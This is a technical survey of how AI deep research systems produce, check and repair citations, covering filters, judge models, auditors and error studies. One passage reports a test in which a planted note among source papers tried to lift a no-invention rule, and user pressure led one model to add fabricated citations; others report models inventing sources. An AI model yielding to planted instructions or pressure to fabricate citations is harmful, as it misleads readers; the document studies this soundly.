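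Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, use a stricter policy. Their system answers questions about photonics, the engineering of devices that use light. It has a "closed-world" rule, under which an answer may cite only passages in the evidence table for the current session. The citation pipeline has five steps:

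1. Give each source a standard identifier, such as the permanent number that publishers assign to a paper.
2. Match every citation in the draft to one of these identifiers.
3. Reject any citation whose identifier is not in the session's evidence.
4. Produce a table that links each claim to the passages supporting it.
5. Release the answer with its references, or abstain.

If a check fails, the system returns once to an earlier stage of its question-answering loop or declines to answer. One bad citation can therefore delay or block an answer that VeriTrace would have printed after removing the marker.

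The closed-world rule identifies sources more precisely than VeriTrace, because it points to individual passages while VeriTrace gives each page one number. But its list of permitted sources covers the whole session. In the bus report, the charging study would be permitted in the section on range, even though the system had retrieved it for another purpose. In blind comparisons, photonics experts preferred this system's answers to those of Google's NotebookLM and of a single call to a GPT model. That result reflects the whole system, including its repeated searches, so we can infer little from it about the citation rule.

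Abstaining suits short answers better than long reports. Suppose 1 percent of markers fall outside the permitted list, each section has 30 markers, and errors occur independently. About 26 percent of sections would then contain at least one bad marker, and about 7 percent would still contain one after a retry. A report with eight sections would have a 43 percent chance of missing at least one section. Retrying only the faulty sentence would avoid most of this loss.

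A third policy is to send the error back to the model. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted how often their system did this and whether the model recovered in *GlucoAgent*. The system forecasts a person's blood glucose up to two hours ahead. It writes no reports, but it must cite evidence for each forecast. The model, Claude Opus 5, writes and runs short programs on the person's glucose readings, meals and activity. Each successful run returns an evidence reference containing a long code computed from the case, the program and its output. The model then submits its forecast with a brief reason and supporting references.

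A checking program compares these references with the ones it has issued for that case. If any reference is invalid, it rejects the submission and returns an error message, and the model can try again until it has used its 16 calls. The program rejected 39 submissions from 24 of the 576 cases, and all 24 cases later passed. Of the rejected submissions, 38 cited a reference that the program had never issued, and one cited the same reference twice.

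This is a good recovery rate, but the check only shows that a reference exists. After a rejection, the model could pass by citing any program it had run, even one unrelated to the stated reason. The counts also don't separate invented references from miscopied ones.

Copying errors are easier to catch in the long codes than in ordinary citation numbers, because a miscopied code almost never matches another valid one. If a model writes 19 instead of 17, the number may match another permitted source and pass the check. A report-writing system could use long codes during drafting and convert them to short numbers at the end, although models may make more mistakes when copying long codes.

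*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) adds a better audit trail to the same policy. A model proposes claims about a recorded episode, each with a pointer to its evidence. A program rejects any claim whose evidence it cannot retrieve and returns the reason to the model. The evidence store keeps the rejected claim and gives any revised version a new identifier. An auditor can then compare the two versions to see whether the model found the right source or just swapped in another that would pass.

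### Paper Pilot and the use of placeholders

A writer can also leave a visible gap where it has no suitable source. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) describes a deep research system that instructs its writer to use only the citation markers attached to its evidence. If evidence is missing, the writer may rank the available evidence again or state in the report that the evidence is insufficient.

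Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested a similar rule in *Paper Pilot*. In each of three tasks, they gave a model four real papers from the preprint server arXiv and asked it to write about 600 words of literature review on six named subtopics, with at least one citation for each. They deliberately chose the last two subtopics so that none of the four papers supported them, which meant the model could not honestly meet the request from the sources it had.

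Each task came with one of two sets of instructions. One allowed the model to cite any literature it knew. The other allowed only the four supplied papers, banned invented citations and told the model to mark unsupported subtopics with a placeholder describing the evidence needed. GPT-4o mini wrote ten drafts for each combination of task and instructions, and GPT-5.2 wrote five, for a total of 90.

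Jha and colleagues scored the drafts with a program instead of a judge model. The program extracted each distinct paper identifier and compared it with the server's records. It counted a citation as fabricated if the identifier did not exist or belonged to a paper whose author or year differed from the draft's. The researchers checked five of these mismatches by hand and confirmed all five.

The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

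| Model | Restricted to supplied papers? | Fabricated citations | Trap subtopics flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 0 of 120 (0–3%) | 0 of 60 (0–6%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0 of 108 (0–3%) | 58 of 60 (89–99%) |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 34 of 135 (19–33%) | 0 of 30 (0–11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0 of 60 (0–6%) | 30 of 30 (89–100%) |

With the restriction, the models fabricated none of their 168 citations and flagged 88 of the 90 gaps. Without it, they flagged none of the gaps. GPT-4o mini covered the trap subtopics in confident prose with no citations, while GPT-5.2 included citations but fabricated a quarter of them.

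The effect on gaps is clear for both models, but the effect on fabrication appears only in GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini, which supplied 108 of the 168 citations, fabricated nothing under either set of instructions. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each citation were an independent trial, when all the citations come from repeated drafts of three tasks.

The results for GPT-5.2 also show how checking citations against a list of permitted sources differs from checking that a source exists. Of its 34 fabricated citations, seven had identifiers that did not exist, and 27 had real identifiers belonging to other papers. *CiteAnchor* (2026), which presents a benchmark for detecting invented citations, found the same pattern. Among the citations it classed as unrecoverable, 35 of 39 arXiv identifiers were valid, but none led to a paper with the cited title. A program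 that only tested whether the identifiers existed would have accepted these 35.

A filter that permitted only the four supplied papers would have removed all 34 fabricated citations. It would also have removed 41 citations to real papers that GPT-5.2 recalled from its training, leaving 60 of the original 135. Some of those papers may have supported the claims beside them, so a removed citation is not always an error. Losing them is reasonable when nobody has checked the papers.

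Paper Pilot's restriction was an instruction in the prompt, with no code to enforce it. Jha and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 would still follow it under pressure. In one test, they hid a note among the supplied papers saying that the restriction no longer applied. Neither model obeyed the note in any of 60 trap subtopics. In another, the user replied to a finished draft that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then added an invented or outside citation in 26 of 36 trap subtopics (72 percent, interval 56 to 84 percent). GPT-5.2 did so in 2 of 24 (8 percent, interval 2 to 26 percent), and its replies otherwise tended to be requests for more papers.

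A filter in code would have removed every one of those added citations, because the user's requests don't change the list. But it would have left the sentences in place without the placeholders that had marked the gaps. The two methods work better together, with an instruction to leave placeholders and a program to enforce the list. The program could also replace a marker that fails the check with a "source needed" note instead of deleting it.

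The experiment has further limits, most of which Jha and colleagues acknowledge. It used two models from one company, neither current, and short drafts with a condensed version of Paper Pilot's instructions. Four sources are also much easier to track than the hundred or so in a deep research report. Because the restricted instructions combined a source list, a ban on invention and permission to leave gaps, the results don't show which of these mattered most.

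The scoring also did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims, so a draft could cite one of the four papers for a claim that the paper never makes and still count as free of fabrication. In a preliminary test on made-up data, Jha and colleagues asked the models to polish an approved paragraph under similar rules. In 28 of 45 cases, the revision still overstated the evidence, mostly by dropping cautious wording. A filter that checks markers would accept all of those revisions if their citations stayed the same.

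### What a low removal count means

How many wrong markers a filter catches depends on how many come from outside the section's permitted list. Suppose a report has 103 markers, as in VeriTrace's run on government investment, and one section may cite 20 of them, including the correct marker for a particular claim. Of the 102 wrong markers for that claim, 19 are on the permitted list and 83 are not.

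If the writer picks a wrong marker at random from all 102, the filter catches it 83 times in 102, or 81 percent. If the writer picks a wrong marker from the 20 it can see, the filter never catches it.

An information boundary makes wrong markers more likely to be permitted numbers, because the writer has no others to copy. Suppose 95 percent of wrong markers come from the permitted numbers and the rest are random picks from all 102. The filter then catches 81 percent of the remaining 5 percent, or about 4 percent of all wrong markers. The filter can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the boundary works better.

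A low removal count does not show that drift is low, because the filter keeps wrong markers that belong to the section's bound set. A section with 50 wrong markers, all from its bound set, would have an empty removal log, while a section with 10 wrong markers picked at random from the whole report would have about eight removals. The first section would look better in the logs despite having five times as many errors.

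Zhao and colleagues expect VeriTrace's filter to have little to remove. Based on VeriTrace's scores, however, each report with DeepSeek still contains an estimated 86 unsupported pairs of a statement and a cited page, and the markers in all of these pairs had passed the filter. Some of the pairs may not be drift, but it is impossible to tell from the removal log how many are.

The stricter test, which checks each paragraph against the records for its own claim, would catch some of these errors. If the plan tied a claim to four of the 20 permitted markers, including the correct one, three wrong markers would still pass and 16 would fail, so a random mix-up within the section would have a 16 in 19 chance of removal. Real mix-ups are probably harder to catch, because a writer is more likely to confuse sources on the same point, and a planner tends to group those sources under the same claim.

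## Having a model compare each claim with its source

An information boundary and a post-filter work on citation numbers and don't compare a sentence with the text it cites. They can therefore miss a marker that points to the wrong source among those assigned to the section, or a claim that exaggerates the source it correctly cites.

An unsupported claim misleads readers whether the marker drifted, the writer exaggerated or the model invented the claim. The main argument for having a judge model check every claim against its source is that it can catch all three problems without knowing which one happened. It can also find a source for a sentence that has no marker, whereas a filter can only delete markers.

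Even an imperfect judge model could remove far more errors than a filter. A VeriTrace report written with DeepSeek has an estimated 322 pairs of statement and cited page. An estimated 86 of these pairs are unsupported, and all 86 passed the post-filter. The judge in DeepResearch Bench agreed with people on 96 percent of supported pairs and 92 percent of unsupported ones. At those rates, a judge would flag 79 of the 86 unsupported pairs and wrongly flag 9 of the 236 supported ones. Deleting every flagged marker would leave about 234 pairs, 97 percent of them supported, compared with 73 percent before. Real gains would probably be smaller, since the agreement rates come from only 100 pairs and the figure of 86 is a judge model's estimate.

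### Four steps from claim to repair

In 2022, Luyu Gao, Zhuyun Dai and colleagues introduced RARR, an early system for checking and correcting text that a model had already written. The full procedure has four steps, though some systems combine or skip a few.

1. **Split the text into claims.** "The agency added two buses and hired six drivers" contains two claims. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so "It fell by 32 percent" becomes "The buses' range fell by 32 percent".
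2. **Fetch the cited text.** A stored quotation is cheap to check, but it may omit the line that supports the claim. The whole page contains that line, but it costs more to process and the judge may overlook the line.
3. **Judge support.** A judge model receives the claim and the source text and decides whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. If a sentence combines facts from two sources, the judge needs both.
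4. **Keep or repair the claim.** The system can keep the sentence, rewrite it, cite a different source, or delete the marker or the whole sentence.

Each repair has its own risk:

| Repair | Example from the bus report | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the sentence | "Electric buses lose a third of their range in winter" becomes "In one city's trial, 20 buses lost 32 percent of their range at −10 °C" | The new wording may introduce another error |
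| Cite a different source | Marker 7 replaces marker 3 after the claim about cabin heating | The new source may only sound relevant |
| Delete the marker | "Passengers found the buses too cold" loses marker 7 | The unsupported claim stays in the report |
| Delete the sentence | The claim about passengers disappears | The claim may be true, with a source that the search missed |

### Tools that only check whether a reference exists

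Some tools described as citation checkers don't check whether a source supports the claim that cites it. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) looks up each reference in scholarly databases such as CrossRef and Semantic Scholar. A language model then compares the reference with the closest record and scores the match from 0 to 10. Two fixed thresholds sort the scores into three labels: an exact match, a real paper with some wrong details, or a paper that does not exist. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model call reviews the case.

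The benchmark has 982 physics references, including 626 that were deliberately corrupted using GPT-4o mini. On the held-out test set, CiteCheck chose the right label 88.9 percent of the time and outperformed GPT, Claude and Gemini models, including versions with web search. Artificial corruptions may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make in real reports.

A tool like this should catch a nonexistent paper or the kind of mismatched identifier GPT-5.2 produced in the Paper Pilot experiment, but it would not catch most drift. If a writer puts the marker for the charging study or the heating study after the 32 percent figure, the reference passes because both studies exist and the reference list describes them correctly.

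### Nomad's citation auditor

Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that chooses its own research questions within a collection of documents or a broad goal, then writes cited reports on what it finds. Its section writer receives the whole record of the research, the content of the cited sources and the report so far, which is the opposite of an information boundary. Jia and colleagues found that citations still went missing and that the model still invented some. They blame the very long input, which makes the model worse at following instructions. Instead of shortening the input, they added a citation auditor, which works on each section after the model has written it:

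1. A program builds a vector index of the citation records, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. The program splits the section into sentences.
3. For each sentence, it retrieves the records closest in meaning.
4. The model that wrote the section receives those records and returns the text with repaired citations.

The instructions tell the model to check every existing citation, replace or remove the wrong ones, and add citations wherever the records support a claim. It must use the citation keys as given and preserve the text as far as possible. If no record supports a claim, the claim stays in the report without a citation, as it does after VeriTrace's filter. But Jia and colleagues write elsewhere that the auditor may make small edits to remove unsupported claims, so it is unclear how often such claims remain.

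The auditor can cite only the records its search retrieves, so if the right one is missing, it may remove a correct marker. For example, the sentence might be "Heating was the main culprit" while the heating study's record describes "auxiliary thermal load". A poor index could rank the brochure above the study because the brochure mentions warm cabins. The instructions also forbid comments about the audit, so the output doesn't include reasons for the changes. A program could at least log the changes by comparing the two versions.

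Nomad also checks claims before it writes the report. When its research agent proposes a finding, a verifier splits the finding into smaller claims and searches the same sources for evidence on each. The verifier does not see the research agent's reasoning, and a program first removes the citations so that they cannot influence the verdict. Each claim scores 0 or 1, and a claim that the verifier cannot settle within its turn limit scores 0. A finding passes if its average score exceeds a threshold, so it can pass with an unsupported part. In one run, the verifier gave 8 out of 10 to a finding about jobs in health care, although the claimed effect on workers' share of national income was only an inference.

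Jia and colleagues compared Nomad with the open-source GPT Researcher and OpenAI's o3-deep-research, using 35 reports per system in each of four settings. A judge model scored each claim against its cited sources, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Setting | GPT Researcher | Nomad | o3-deep-research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and development, documents supplied | 27.6 | 50.9 | 74.5 |
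| AI agents, papers supplied | 36.1 | 45.5 | 82.4 |
| Health and development, web search only | 47.8 | 59.5 | 72.9 |
| AI agents, web search only | 40.0 | 68.2 | 79.4 |

Nomad beat GPT Researcher, which used the same main model, but was well behind o3-deep-research in every comparison. Having two separate checks therefore does not guarantee well-supported claims. The results also don't show how much the auditor helped, because Jia and colleagues never ran Nomad without it.

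The scoring method also rewards deleting citations. A claim scores 0 with a citation that doesn't support it and 0.3 with no citation. The auditor can therefore raise the score by removing a bad marker and leaving the sentence unchanged, even though the claim is no better supported.

### Searching the sources for numbers

A fixed rule can do part of the judge's work. Jia and colleagues also score reports with a program that extracts each number and looks for it in the sources cited in the same sentence. If the number isn't there, the program searches the sources cited elsewhere in the section, then those in the rest of the report. If it finds the number in one of these other sources, it labels the number "misattributed".

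This test can catch drift that a post-filter cannot. Suppose the sentence about a 32 percent loss has marker 7, and marker 4 appears elsewhere in the same section. The post-filter permits both markers, but the program finds "32" only in source 4 and flags the sentence. Nomad uses the test only to score finished reports, but a writing system could run it before publication and send flagged sentences to a judge model.

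Matching numbers can't check most claims about causes or opinions, because they contain no number, and a matching number may refer to something else. Jia and colleagues give the example of a report that cites a source for 15 percent revenue growth when the source's figure is for growth in the number of users.

### Repairing citations in EvidenT

The assistant that Kabra and colleagues built for Bloomberg also repairs citations with a fixed rule, but it does so before a model writes the answer. As described earlier, a model first copies relevant passages from the retrieved documents, each with a web address. A program then measures how much of each passage appears in the document at that address:

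```
overlap = five-word sequences in both the passage and the document
          --------------------------------------------------------
                  five-word sequences in the passage
```

The program then chooses one of four actions:

- If the overlap is above 0.7, it keeps the passage and its address.
- If the overlap is above 0 but no higher than 0.7, it keeps the address and cuts the passage down to the matching part.
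- If the overlap is 0, it searches the other retrieved documents and substitutes the address of one that matches above 0.7.
- If no document matches, it drops the passage.

Cutting passages down suits the errors that Kabra and colleagues observed, because the smaller model's partly invented passages often began accurately before departing from the source. These made up 16.4 percent of its passages.

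However, a passage can meet the threshold even if the model has changed a number. For example, a passage of 25 words contains 21 five-word sequences. If the model changes "32 percent" to "23 percent" in the middle, it breaks five of them. The overlap is then 16 out of 21, or 0.76, so the program keeps the passage. A higher threshold would catch more such changes but lose more evidence. In tests with the 70-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the share of passages kept from 91 to 81 percent.

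The other gap affects the repair itself, because the program looks for another document only when the overlap is exactly zero. Suppose the model copies a passage from the transit agency's trial report but gives it the address of the charging study, and both documents contain the phrase "the transit agency's electric bus fleet". The program would find that small overlap, keep the wrong address and cut the passage down to the shared phrase. This could happen often with company documents that reuse standard wording. Comparing every passage with all the retrieved documents and choosing the best match would avoid the problem.

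With the 70-billion-parameter model, 93 percent of EvidenT's answers cited at least one document that experts had picked, compared with 73 percent when the model simply wrote an answer with citations. This gain cannot be attributed to the alignment step alone, because EvidenT also gives the answer writer a short list of passages instead of whole documents.

After the alignment step, another model call writes the answer and copies the addresses again, so drift could return. Drift seems rare here because the answers are almost entirely copied text, with about 98 percent of their ten-word sequences appearing in the cited documents. A research report paraphrases and combines its sources, so this kind of matching would reject many correct sentences. It would work better on the quotations in an evidence store, before any paraphrasing.

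### Adding citations after writing

A system can also write the draft without citations and add them afterward. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes models that produce text and markers together from systems that write a draft first and then add or check citations. Earlier studies of the two approaches used different data and measures, so their results were hard to compare.

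Claude's research feature adds citations in a separate step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that divides the question among subagents, which search in parallel, and then combines their findings. When the system has enough information, it passes the findings to a citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong.

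This design avoids much of the repeated copying that causes drift, because the citation agent places each marker only once. But the agent has to rediscover which document supports each sentence after several models have summarised and reworded the evidence. Anthropic says the step ensures all claims are properly attributed, but gives no accuracy figure for the agent.

A citation agent must also be able to conclude that no source fits. *SAFE* (2025) presents a method that cites one sentence at a time. A classifier first predicts whether the sentence needs no reference, one or several, using features such as its length and readability. Another program then looks for the sources. The method correctly attributed more than half of the sentences taken from Perplexity and DeepSeek, but it could not detect when no quotation backed a statement. A method with that limitation can make an invented claim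 look more reliable by adding a citation. Even when a source fits, it may not be the one the writer used.

### Predicting a bad citation from inside the model

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) try to detect unsupported citations by examining the model's internal calculations as it produces the digit in a marker, rather than by comparing the claim with the source text.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer makes two updates to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The attention update brings in information from earlier text, including the source documents. The feed-forward update mainly adds knowledge stored during training. Dassen and colleagues calculate four scores from these updates, two of which use cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point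 in opposite directions.

| Score | Calculation | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | Cosine similarity between the digit's final hidden state and an average of the source documents' final states, weighted by attention | How closely the marker fits the sources the model attends to |
| First-token attention | Share of attention on the first token of the input | How much the model combines information before citing |
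| Parametric force | Length of the feed-forward update | How strongly stored knowledge affects the marker |
| Pathway alignment | Cosine similarity between the attention and feed-forward updates | Whether the sources and stored knowledge push in the same direction |

The test used reports by two small Llama models, which were given up to 15 news-track documents in English for each report. A larger Llama model judged whether the cited document supported each statement. It labelled 93 of 301 citation digits as bad for the 3-billion-parameter model and 107 of 572 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Dassen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the four scores. They split the data by report, so no report appeared in both the training and test data.

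The best classifier had an AUC of 0.737 on the 8-billion-parameter model. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a bad citation a higher risk score than a good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The abstract reports a gain of up to 37.5 percent over earlier methods, but that figure is relative to a baseline of only 0.536. Perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the model's output is under its own predictions, reached 0.670 without a trained classifier.

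Of the citations the classifier flagged, 33 percent were bad (its precision), and it flagged 69 percent of the bad citations (its recall). If those rates held for all 572 citations, it would flag about 220, of which 74 would be bad and 146 good. Deleting the flagged citations would cut the share of bad citations from 19 to about 10 percent, but it would also remove almost a third of the good ones.

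The scores are therefore too weak to justify deleting citations, but they could help decide which ones a judge model should check. Checking only the flagged citations would save about 60 percent of the work but miss 31 percent of the bad ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest printing a warning asterisk beside suspicious markers. To show how readily readers trust citations, they deliberately cited Shakespeare's sonnets for a claim about trust and disclosed this at the end of the paper.

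The patterns also differed between the two models. In the smaller model, all four scores were higher for correct citations. In the larger one, parametric force and first-token attention were still higher, but the pattern for the other two scores depended on the type of classifier. A developer would probably have to train a new classifier for each model, and would need access to the model's internal states, which commercial services generally do not provide.

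### The costs of checking

Checking each claim-source pair separately would take 322 calls for the average VeriTrace report with DeepSeek, compared with about 225 calls for all the research and writing. Most of these calls would be short, and a system could check several claims at once. Kabra and colleagues estimate that methods with several passes or separate verification models, such as the 2025 citation-verification system VeriCite by Qian, Fan and colleagues, take two to three times as long as a single pass. EvidenT's fixed rule and extra model call add about two seconds to a ten-second answer. That difference matters for a live assistant, but much less for a report that already takes several minutes to produce.

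A checker may also repeat the writer's mistakes. In Nomad, the same model writes a section and audits it. If the model took a trial of 20 buses as evidence about electric buses in general, it may well accept the same inference during the audit. A different model could help, but it would need testing. When Jia and colleagues changed the verifier that checks Nomad's findings, the support score for web-based health reports ranged from 39.7 with Gemma 4 31B to 67.8 with o4-mini. For reports on AI agents, Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest score.

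Repairs can also damage correct text. As described earlier, OpenAI's deep research agent lost supported claims and citations when it revised its own reports. If an auditor is supposed to change only the markers, a program can enforce this by removing the markers from both versions and rejecting the edit if the remaining words differ. This would also prevent the auditor from correcting exaggerated claims, so those would need a separate rewriting step.

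An auditor can also conflict with an information boundary. Suppose the section on costs repeats the 32 percent figure with marker 12, the charging study. An auditor that can search the whole evidence store could replace marker 12 with marker 4, the trial that contains the figure. But source 4 is not on that section's permitted list, so a post-filter running afterward would delete the correct marker. To keep the repair, the program would have to add source 4 to the list once the auditor had confirmed that it supports the claim. The list would then depend partly on the auditor's judgment, and the filter would also let mistaken repairs through.

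## Which citation errors occur and which ones the two safeguards can catch

If most citation errors are markers that point outside the section's permitted sources, the boundary and the filter can remove most of them with little compute. If most are missing markers or wrong markers that point to permitted sources, the system also needs a model that reads the sources.

### Invented addresses and wrong papers

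*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best evidence that out-of-set errors are common. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses in reports collected for DeepResearch Bench. When a page did not load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted the address as invented if there was none. By this test, two deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, and eight models with ordinary web search invented 4.8 percent. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but the archive has never saved some real pages, and counting those as invented when they fail to load would push the figures up.

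The two agents included in the average also differed widely. Google's invented 13.3 percent of its addresses and OpenAI's 3.5 percent, although both had a citation accuracy of about 80 percent on the same benchmark. Invented addresses could explain much of the inaccuracy for Google's agent but only a small part of it for OpenAI's. The exact shares can't be calculated because one measure counts addresses and the other counts pairs of statement and page. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect the agent.

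Both agents date from 2025, but some newer systems still invent sources. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked several deep research agents to find scientific articles published before 2005. Qwen3.7-Plus returned 60 different citations over five runs. Of these, 27 were invented, 31 referred to real papers but got some details wrong, and 2 were correct. Even Claude Opus 5 had submissions rejected in 24 of GlucoAgent's 576 cases.

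Biomedical agents show the opposite pattern. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents unsolved research questions and ten biomedical search tools. Only 0.7 percent of their 4,863 citations had an identifier that led nowhere. A judge model rated 15.9 percent of the rest as leading to a paper that did not support the claim, and a judge from another model family rated 10.6 percent that way. Even on the lower estimate, citations to real papers that did not support the claim outnumbered citations to nonexistent papers by about 15 to 1.

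A citation to a real but wrong paper can also come from outside the retrieved set. One agent reported that a vaccine was about 91 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and named the right trial, but gave the identifier of an eye study. A filter would have removed this citation if the agent had never retrieved the eye study. Jeong checks whether each paper exists and whether it supports the claim, but these checks don't show whether the agent had retrieved it.

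Two other studies come closer to measuring in-set errors. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) splits answers into single claims and checks each claim against the pages cited directly after it, then against the other pages cited in the answer. A substantial fraction of the claims were supported only by those other pages. A filter that allows any page cited in the answer would leave these misplaced markers in place.

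In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers, and a post-filter has the same weakness.

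### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues give the most detailed account of how these errors arise inside a deep research system. They compare each agent's output with the material that agent received, which makes it possible to tell a new error from an inherited one. For every sampled sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) applies four tests and stops at the first failure:

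1. It copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It discards the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these do not support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

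Each type occurred in AI-Q, Nvidia's system:

| Error type | What the agent wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Commands for scheduling extra computing capacity, with a link to Google's official documentation | The agent invented the commands |
| Uncited input reliance | A claim that a model's attention can show which data it used | The claim came from a passage with no citation |
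| Uncited output | Berkshire Hathaway's plan in 1992 to keep most of its major holdings | The agent dropped the link to the company's letter |
| Insufficient citations | Average durations of 10 and 27 months for two parts of central banks' reserves | The figures came from a different World Bank document |

The World Bank example is citation drift in the strict sense, since the system had the right source but the marker pointed to a different one. The hallucination category is broad because it includes sentences with only partial support, such as exaggerations. The order of the tests also hides some drift, because a sentence with both an invented detail and a wrong marker counts only as a hallucination.

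Hirsch and colleagues trace the errors in a finished report to their origin, starting with sentences that the cited sources do not support. For each sentence, they first check whether the last agent handled it correctly. If it did, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the check. Because they check the last agent first, they tend to attribute errors to it. For example, if a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, they attribute the error entirely to the orchestrator.

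The judge's 76 percent agreement with people was measured on 50 sentences. Two graduate students labelled each sentence, and a third settled their disagreements. Before those were settled, the two students' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's kappa against the final labels was 0.62, only a little lower. All 50 sentences came from AI-Q, so the judge may be less reliable on other systems.

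### Different errors in three systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied these tests to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the third-ranked open-source system on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard. They used 20 English questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Researcher's model | Nemotron Nano 30B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-20b |
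| Citation recall of final reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Orchestrator's sampled sentences with errors | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Final errors that are hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

Hirsch and colleagues calculated these recall figures after removing every citation to an address that the system had not retrieved. They do not report how many they removed, so the study does not show how common out-of-set errors were. Even after this filter, which used one list for the whole report, about 41 percent of the sentences that needed a citation lacked support in AI-Q, the best of the three.

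In AI-Q, missing markers made up 48 percent of the orchestrator's errors. They fall outside the debate over in-set and out-of-set errors, because a sentence without a marker cites no source. Some of these sentences may have had an invented address that was removed before scoring, but the orchestrator also dropped real citations, as with the Berkshire letter.

MS-Agent sometimes makes a more unusual error, leaving internal codes in the report where source addresses should be. It files its findings in notes, each with a short code such as 02e74b and a list of source addresses, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace the codes with the addresses. Readers can't look up the codes, so Hirsch and colleagues gave the report no credit for them.

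A post-filter that recognises the format of these codes would catch them, because they are not permitted source numbers. Deleting them would discard useful information. A program could instead look up each note and print its addresses, but this might attach several sources to a sentence when only one of them supports it.

TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real sources. This was the system's typical error, and no filter would catch it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, so a reader might not suspect a problem.

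Results from the three systems suggest that weaker models hallucinate more. Hallucinations made up 79 percent of the errors by AI-Q's researcher, which runs a small model, but only 31 percent of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they made up 92 percent of the researcher's errors and none of the orchestrator's. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout and hallucinates at every stage.

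Hirsch and colleagues describe this link as observational because they did not run one system with different models in the same role. The agents also do different jobs. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent, made errors in only 0.9 percent of its sentences when summarising single pages, which is probably much easier than combining several pages, whichever model does it.

### Two repairs to AI-Q

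Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English questions in the benchmark. The first replaced the researchers' notes with word-for-word snippets from the pages that the notes cited. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Version | Report quality | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
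|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without lowering report quality. But 5 points is only about one standard error of the difference if the runs are treated as independent, so chance could explain the gains. Comparing the runs question by question might give a firmer answer. The evidence that snippets improve precision is somewhat stronger, with a gain of 6.5 points.

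The added instruction also changed the types of error. Missing markers fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors, but all citation faults together fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so the other two faults, uncited input reliance and insufficient citations, must have grown from about 22 to 47 percent. The orchestrator may have followed the instruction partly by adding citations that did not cover the whole claim. A filter would accept those citations, so a report could look better cited while some of its errors changed to a type the filter can't catch.

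Neither repair tests an information boundary, because the orchestrator still received evidence for the whole report.

### Right answers with incomplete citations

A wrong statement and a badly cited one need different repairs. Buchmann and Gurevych illustrate this with a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model answers "1960", no citation can support the answer, and they call this a response failure. If it gives the right date but doesn't cite the document about the capital, its evidence is incomplete. They call this a citation failure, and adding the missing marker would fix it.

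Buchmann and Gurevych used questions with known answers and known evidence to separate the two. Each model received about 20 documents, and the main score covered only the questions it answered correctly. GPT-5.2 had the best results of the 18 models they tested. When a single document contained the evidence, GPT-5.2 cited that document for every correct answer.

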